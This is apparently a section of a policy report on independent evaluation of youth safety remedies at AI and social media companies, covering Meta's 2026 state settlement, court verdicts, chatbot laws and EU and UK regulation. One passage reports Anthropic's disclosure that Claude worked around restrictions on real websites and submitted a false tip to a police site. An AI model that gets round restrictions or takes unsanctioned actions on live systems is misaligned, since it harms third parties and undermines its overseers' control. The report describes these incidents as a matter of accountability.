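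Government institutes don't depend on AI companies for money. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network of these institutes from ten countries and blocs, including Britain, the United States, Kenya and the European Union. But Britain's institute, which published the paper, began without legal power to demand access to unreleased models, so it too has relied on the companies' goodwill. Governments may also be lenient with companies whose investment they want.

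### Few of these evaluators study users

The embedded evaluators mostly study what advanced models might do, such as deceive their developers or speed up AI research. Apollo is looking for attempts to undermine oversight, METR is looking for bad behaviour during training and failures in OpenAI's monitoring, and Transluce is assessing the quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation. None of the projects in OpenAI's November announcement concerns parental alerts, break reminders or emotional dependence.

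One exception is a Transluce evaluation on mental health, which the AI Evaluator Forum lists among the early uses of its standard. Another is the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests how chatbots answer teenagers, though not what happens to real teenagers afterwards. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people.

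Companies could correct this fairly easily. An evaluator studying parental alerts would need to know how many teenagers have linked accounts, how many alerts the system generates, how many of those the reviewers pass on and how long each takes to arrive. To learn whether the alerts help, it would also need to follow some families afterwards, with their consent. It wouldn't need source code or unreleased models, and the information it did need wouldn't tell a competitor much about how to build a better model.

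### What Anthropic found when it checked itself

Sometimes only the company can notice a problem. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that during testing or internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

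In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic had records connecting it to similar incidents on other websites. The police could see a strange message, but they had no easy way to know about the other incidents or that an AI company's test had produced the tip.

The report is a point in favour of self-monitoring, because Anthropic disclosed embarrassing behaviour and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, even though it judged the impact minimal. But the company took about two months to detect and report the false tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". It also decided when to look, which cases to describe and how serious they were.

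These incidents concern a model's actions on websites, but similar problems apply to distress among a chatbot's users. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI held records of people losing touch with reality but wasn't yet searching them for signs of it. An outside evaluator who regularly read a random sample of records might shorten such delays, but could miss rare events. If one session in 100,000 goes wrong, an evaluator who reads 10,000 sessions at random has only about a 10% chance of seeing one. Companies still need to search all their records automatically, and an evaluator could check whether the search works.

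### Privacy, secrets, cost and expertise

Chats about suicide, sex or delusions are among the most private records a company can hold. People who write to ChatGPT at their worst moments haven't agreed to let researchers read their messages, and a teenager might stop asking for help if they thought a stranger would read theirs. The AI Evaluator Forum accepts this objection and allows companies to withhold customers' sensitive data.

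An evaluator often wouldn't need to read the chats. It could write an analysis, run it on the company's secure computers and take away only totals, leaving out any group so small that its total could identify someone. Statistical agencies already let researchers use confidential records in a similar way. OpenAI and MIT's 2025 research on emotional conversations showed that this can work for chatbots too.

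But the evaluator then has to trust that the company has supplied complete records. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal to secretly change something and see whether the person responsible for reporting it does so. Evaluators could apply this idea by opening test accounts, holding 50 conversations about a crisis and checking that all 50 appear in the data. If the company's records left out 10% of such conversations at random, the chance of all 50 appearing would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The accounts would have to look like ordinary ones, because the test would not work if the company could recognise them.

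Companies have a legitimate reason to keep training methods from competitors, so trade secrets are a stronger objection when evaluators study how a company trains its models than when they study whether a break reminder works. But a company that redacts a report should give a written reason, set a time limit on the redaction, and let the evaluators tell readers what kind of evidence is missing. Someone outside the company's management should also receive the full report. Transluce's full report goes to a board committee, but a regulator would be more independent.

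The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes paying for audits through a system much like the one in Gujarat. AI companies would pay fees into a common pool, and a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them neutrally. This would stop companies from choosing their own auditors, but the fee would be voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out, unlike the plants in Gujarat.

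The cost would be small for the largest companies. A 0.5% levy on ChatGPT's advertising revenue alone, at $1 billion a year, would raise $5 million, enough to pay 20 evaluators $250,000 each. A levy based on revenue would also cost a small company less than a fixed fee, though small companies might still struggle to spare the staff time for an audit.

Independent experts may be hard to find, because the people who best understand advanced models often work for the companies that make them. A rule against every past connection could leave too few evaluators. OpenAI's terms include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which seem a reasonable compromise if they cover job offers as well as past jobs. But judging remedies for users takes different skills. Child psychiatrists, survey researchers and people who run clinical trials can judge whether a parental alert prevents harm, and many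 more of them have no ties to an AI company.

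## What do laws, lawsuits and settlements now require of companies' remedies?

Most laws and settlements require companies to provide particular features, such as a time limit or a crisis message, and few require anyone to check whether harm falls. Meta's 2026 settlement with American states has a detailed list of features and gives an outside auditor wide access to the company's data, but it sets no target for teenagers' sleep, distress or self-harm. The European Union's rules for large platforms come closer to requiring companies to reduce harm. The rules for chatbots are lighter than those for social media, although lawsuits over chatbots are multiplying.

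### What Meta agreed with the states

News reports gave different totals for the settlement because Meta made two agreements on the same day, 26 August 2026. The main agreement, with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories (51 in all), is worth up to $17.1 billion, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Hilgers Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026). Texas made its own deal for more than $1 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the combined total at roughly $18 billion. Meta's figure of 52 attorneys general covers both deals. Florida and New Mexico are not part of either agreement.

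Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) describe the main changes for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, which only a parent can lift
- a block on both apps from midnight to 6 am, which also needs a parent's permission to lift
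- muted notifications overnight and during school hours
- prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes in a day
- like counts hidden by default
- no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- a choice of a feed without personalised recommendations, and a way to turn off autoplay
- a response within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content

The daily limit is much stronger than the prompts TikTok tested, because it ends the session instead of suggesting that the teenager stop. It would take away an hour from a teenager who scrolls for three hours a day, but wouldn't affect one who scrolls for 100 minutes. Direct messages don't count towards the limit, and teenagers can still open another company's app.

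The settlement also requires Instagram to hide like counts by default for teenagers in the participating states. In 2021, Instagram chose to leave them visible unless users changed a setting.

Other features, such as the feed without recommendations, work only if teenagers or their parents choose them. Few may do so, judging by the low use of "Take a Break". Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, told Bansal and Hendrix (2026) for *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the deal does not change infinite scroll. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law, objected that the deal relies too heavily on parents and too little on changing the algorithms that keep children on the apps.

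### Money that depends on competitors

Meta will pay about $12.7 billion over ten years whatever its competitors do. That averages $1.27 billion a year, or about 2% of its 2025 profit of roughly $60 billion. It owes the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and make matching payments. Bansal and Hendrix also name Snap among the competitors whose obligations matter. If the competitors accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit drops to one hour and its night block runs from 10 pm to 7 am.

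Meta has publicly urged YouTube and TikTok to join, even though their joining would cost Meta billions and tighten its own limits. It says teenagers who are restricted on one app move to another. Any remedy that binds only one company has this weakness, and Meta would also lose fewer users to its competitors if they had the same limits. But the competitors have little reason to accept the restrictions and payments voluntarily, so the tighter limits may never take effect.

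None of these conditions concerns teenagers' health, so Meta would pay the same amount whether or not the time limit improved their sleep.

### The auditor and the timetable

Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices must agree on an independent auditor. The auditor can question staff, see raw data and internal documents, and take concerns directly to the states. If it finds a material weakness, Meta has to draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

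This auditor will have far better access than outsiders who test Instagram from made-up accounts, and Meta can't choose it alone. However, Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, one of the campaign groups behind the 2025 test of Instagram, said the auditor would ensure the protections "are actually effective". But the auditor's task is to evaluate how Meta carries out the terms, so a time limit could pass the audit without making teenagers better off.

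A less noticed term forbids Meta from making false or misleading statements about its safety features. A court might now apply it to a claim like the one Instagram made in 2021 about how many teenagers kept "Take a Break" on.

The court entered the judgment on the day of the announcement, and it took effect the next day, PPC Land reported. Meta has a year to reach a specified accuracy in telling children under 13, teenagers and adults apart. Most of the duties don't bind Meta until late February 2027, so nobody can judge the results yet.

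Groups that usually criticise Meta disagreed about the settlement. Common Sense Media's founder, James Steyer, called it proof that "the prospect of paying real money works". His colleague Holly Grosshans told Jackson (2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*) that it was imperfect but included many protections the group had fought for. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called it a bad deal for all internet users, especially teenagers (Greene, 2026, *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*). Jackson also describes a constitutional objection that no court had to decide, because Meta agreed to the terms. The objection is that the states obtained concessions that courts would have struck down if a law had imposed them.

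### The verdicts in New Mexico and Los Angeles

New Mexico won penalties against Meta without the company's agreement. On 24 March 2026, a jury found that Meta had misled the public about the risks its apps posed to children. PPC Land reported that the jury counted 75,000 violations of a consumer protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The evidence included an undercover profile of a 13-year-old girl that attracted child abusers. Witnesses and lawyers also referred to the 2025 test of Instagram's safety features, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026). Independent testing can therefore have legal consequences even when the testers have no powers of their own.

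A judge then heard the state's claim that Meta had created a public nuisance, a harm to the community that a court can order someone to repair. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court (2026) ordered Meta on 6 August to pay another $567 million. The Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that $420 million of this is for treating young people. The judge also told Meta to cap young people's hours on its apps, limit how its chatbots interact with children, handle reports of child sexual abuse better and improve its age checks.

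Meta must report in writing twice a year on its progress with each measure, according to News From The States. The state reviews the information banners and the educational campaign that the judge ordered. The reports could show that Meta has built what the judge ordered, but a company's own progress reports are a poor way to find out whether the measures helped.

The judge had less freedom than the states had in negotiation. News From The States reported that he repeatedly cited two limits on what he could order: the First Amendment, which protects speech, and Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post. Meta said it would appeal both the jury's verdict and the judge's ruling. It can also ask to delay payment until the appeal is over, though it would owe interest if it lost.

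On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive products that harmed a young user, and awarded her $6 million. Meta disputed the verdict, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal. The award doesn't require either company to change anything. It is important because thousands of individuals and school districts have brought similar suits. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) points out that the August settlement leaves those suits in place. Each verdict for a plaintiff makes it more likely that a company will have to pay for harm, which matters more to its choice of remedy than one award of $6 million.

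### Rules and lawsuits for chatbots

California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, was among the first state laws on companion chatbots. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, which probably includes ChatGPT. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, including referrals to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break.

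OpenAI's reminder for teenagers is supposed to appear after 90 minutes, so the law requires less than the company already promises. But the law adds enforcement, because people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 each time.

From July 2027, operators must also tell the state each year how many crisis referrals they made. That figure can rise without users becoming any safer.

New York's attorney general enforces a similar law, in force since November 2025. Washington's House Bill 2225, passed in 2026, goes further by forbidding companion chatbots from using manipulative techniques to keep minors engaged. This rule governs the product itself, but someone will have to decide when a chatbot's warmth becomes manipulation.

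OpenAI has also tried to help write the rules. In January 2026 it merged its proposed California ballot measure with a competing one from Common Sense Media. The joint measure would have required age checks, parental controls and independent safety audits, with audit results reported to the state's attorney general. The sponsors later dropped the ballot campaign and sought legislation instead.

Such a law would also have bound OpenAI's competitors, and a company that helps write the rules can hope for milder ones. Despite the partnership, the review of ChatGPT for Teens was not favorable.

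Attorneys general have asked for more than the new laws require. In December 2025, dozens of them wrote to AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, about replies that flattered users or encouraged delusions. They wanted outside audits, and evaluators who could publish without the company's approval. The letter isn't binding, but the attorneys general warned the companies that existing consumer protection laws might apply.

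Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

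No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI's reply shows that a company can use a remedy it built as a defence before anyone has established that the remedy works. The suits could make that defence riskier, because if the states win, a company that advertises a safety feature would need evidence for what it says about the feature. Companies would then take less legal risk by not mentioning weak features than by praising them.

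### Auditors in Europe, Britain and Washington

The European Union's Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to minors and to mental health, and take reasonable and effective measures against them. The law doesn't prescribe a particular time limit or warning for users, so a regulator can ask whether the company's chosen remedy is adequate.

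In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the law. It said TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and its parental controls required time and skill from parents. TikTok rejected the finding. The Commission applied a stricter test than any of the American rules described here, because offering the tools wasn't enough.

Each large platform must also pay for an independent audit every year. The platform picks the auditor, much as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there, but the law forbids fees that depend on the result and bars auditors who have recently sold the company other services. The platform can reject an auditor's recommendation if it explains why, and can remove confidential information before publishing the report.

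The Act's provision for researchers may prove more useful. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for a platform's internal data, including data on whether its remedies reduce risk. The regulator decides whether they qualify, though the platform can ask for changes to the request to protect trade secrets or security. If a similar right covered ChatGPT's conversations, researchers could study parental alerts without needing an invitation from OpenAI. It is unclear how far the Act covers a chatbot's own replies, because lawmakers designed it for services that host or search for other people's content.

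Britain's Online Safety Act requires services that children are likely to use to assess the risks to them and reduce those risks. The regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes of recommended measures, and a company that follows them counts as having met the duty. Ofcom can demand information, fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and require a report, at the company's expense, from an expert Ofcom has appointed or approved. Ofcom therefore has more control over the choice of expert than the EU has over the choice of platforms' auditors. The Act was written before chatbots became common, and it doesn't cover some of them.

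The newest American arrangement is voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026, agreeing to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

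### Features or results?

The table sets out whether each arrangement asks for features or for less harm, and what it leaves to the company.

| Arrangement | What it asks for | Who checks | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta settlement | Features, response times and accurate age checks | A jointly chosen auditor and the states | Whether to follow most of the auditor's advice |
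| New Mexico order | Features and payments for treatment | The state, using Meta's reports | Much of how to build the features |
| California's SB 243 | Features and counts of referrals | The state and people who sue | How to detect distress |
| EU Digital Services Act | Effective reduction of risk | Paid auditors, regulators and researchers | Which remedies to try and which auditor to hire |
| UK Online Safety Act | Reduction of risk, usually through listed measures | Ofcom | Whether to follow the code or another method |
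| White House accord | Internal teams and auditors | Auditors the companies hire | Whether to take part and which auditor to hire |

Rules that require specific features are easy to check, since an inspector can open an app and see whether a teenager can dismiss the time limit. They also stop a company from quietly weakening a remedy, as Instagram did with hidden like counts. But they can preserve a tool that doesn't work. A law that requires a break reminder every three hours still applies even if a trial finds that everyone presses "Keep chatting", and the company can cite the reminder in court. Britain's codes explicitly protect companies that adopt the listed measures. Companies need to know what the law expects, so this protection is reasonable as long as the regulator updates its list when a measure fails.

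A duty to reduce harm avoids that problem but is much harder to enforce. Suppose a law required a company to cut the share of teenage users in serious distress by a fifth. If 10% are in distress, surveys of about 3,200 teenagers each, before and after, would have a good chance of detecting a fall to 8%. Rarer harms require far larger samples. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and detecting a fall to 0.12% would take about 235,000 people each time. In practice, only a company that scans its users' conversations could count so many, so a strict duty would encourage more scanning of very private chats.

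The company could also meet its target by removing teenagers from its product. In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill to keep children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it might lead to a total ban on minors' use. His worry was plausible, since no company can promise that a chatbot will never give a bad reply. A ban might be right for the most dangerous companion apps. But banning minors from a product like ChatGPT could push some teenagers towards those apps, which did far worse in simulated conversations about suicide.

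Rules about features also need personal data, which weakens the privacy argument for preferring them. A time limit for teenagers works only if the company knows which users are teenagers. The New Mexico order calls for software that infers age from signals such as a user's friends and posts. But PBS reported that federal privacy law stops the court from ordering Meta to collect personal data from children under 13 or track them. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell University, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta is trying to move the whole industry to strict age verification. Adults would then have to prove their age too, or accept a teenager's settings when the software guesses wrong.

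The better compromise is probably to require a few features that are easy to inspect, and to have the company test whether they reduce harm and publish the results. A company has less reason to exclude teenagers if it has to report a result but doesn't have to meet a fixed target. It could test a new limit by introducing it for a random half of users first.

The Meta settlement missed that opportunity by giving every teenager in the participating states the same protections. If Meta leaves its apps unchanged in Florida, which didn't sign, researchers might still learn something by comparing teenagers there with those in the participating states. But one state makes a poor comparison group, and Florida has its own law restricting children's social media accounts.
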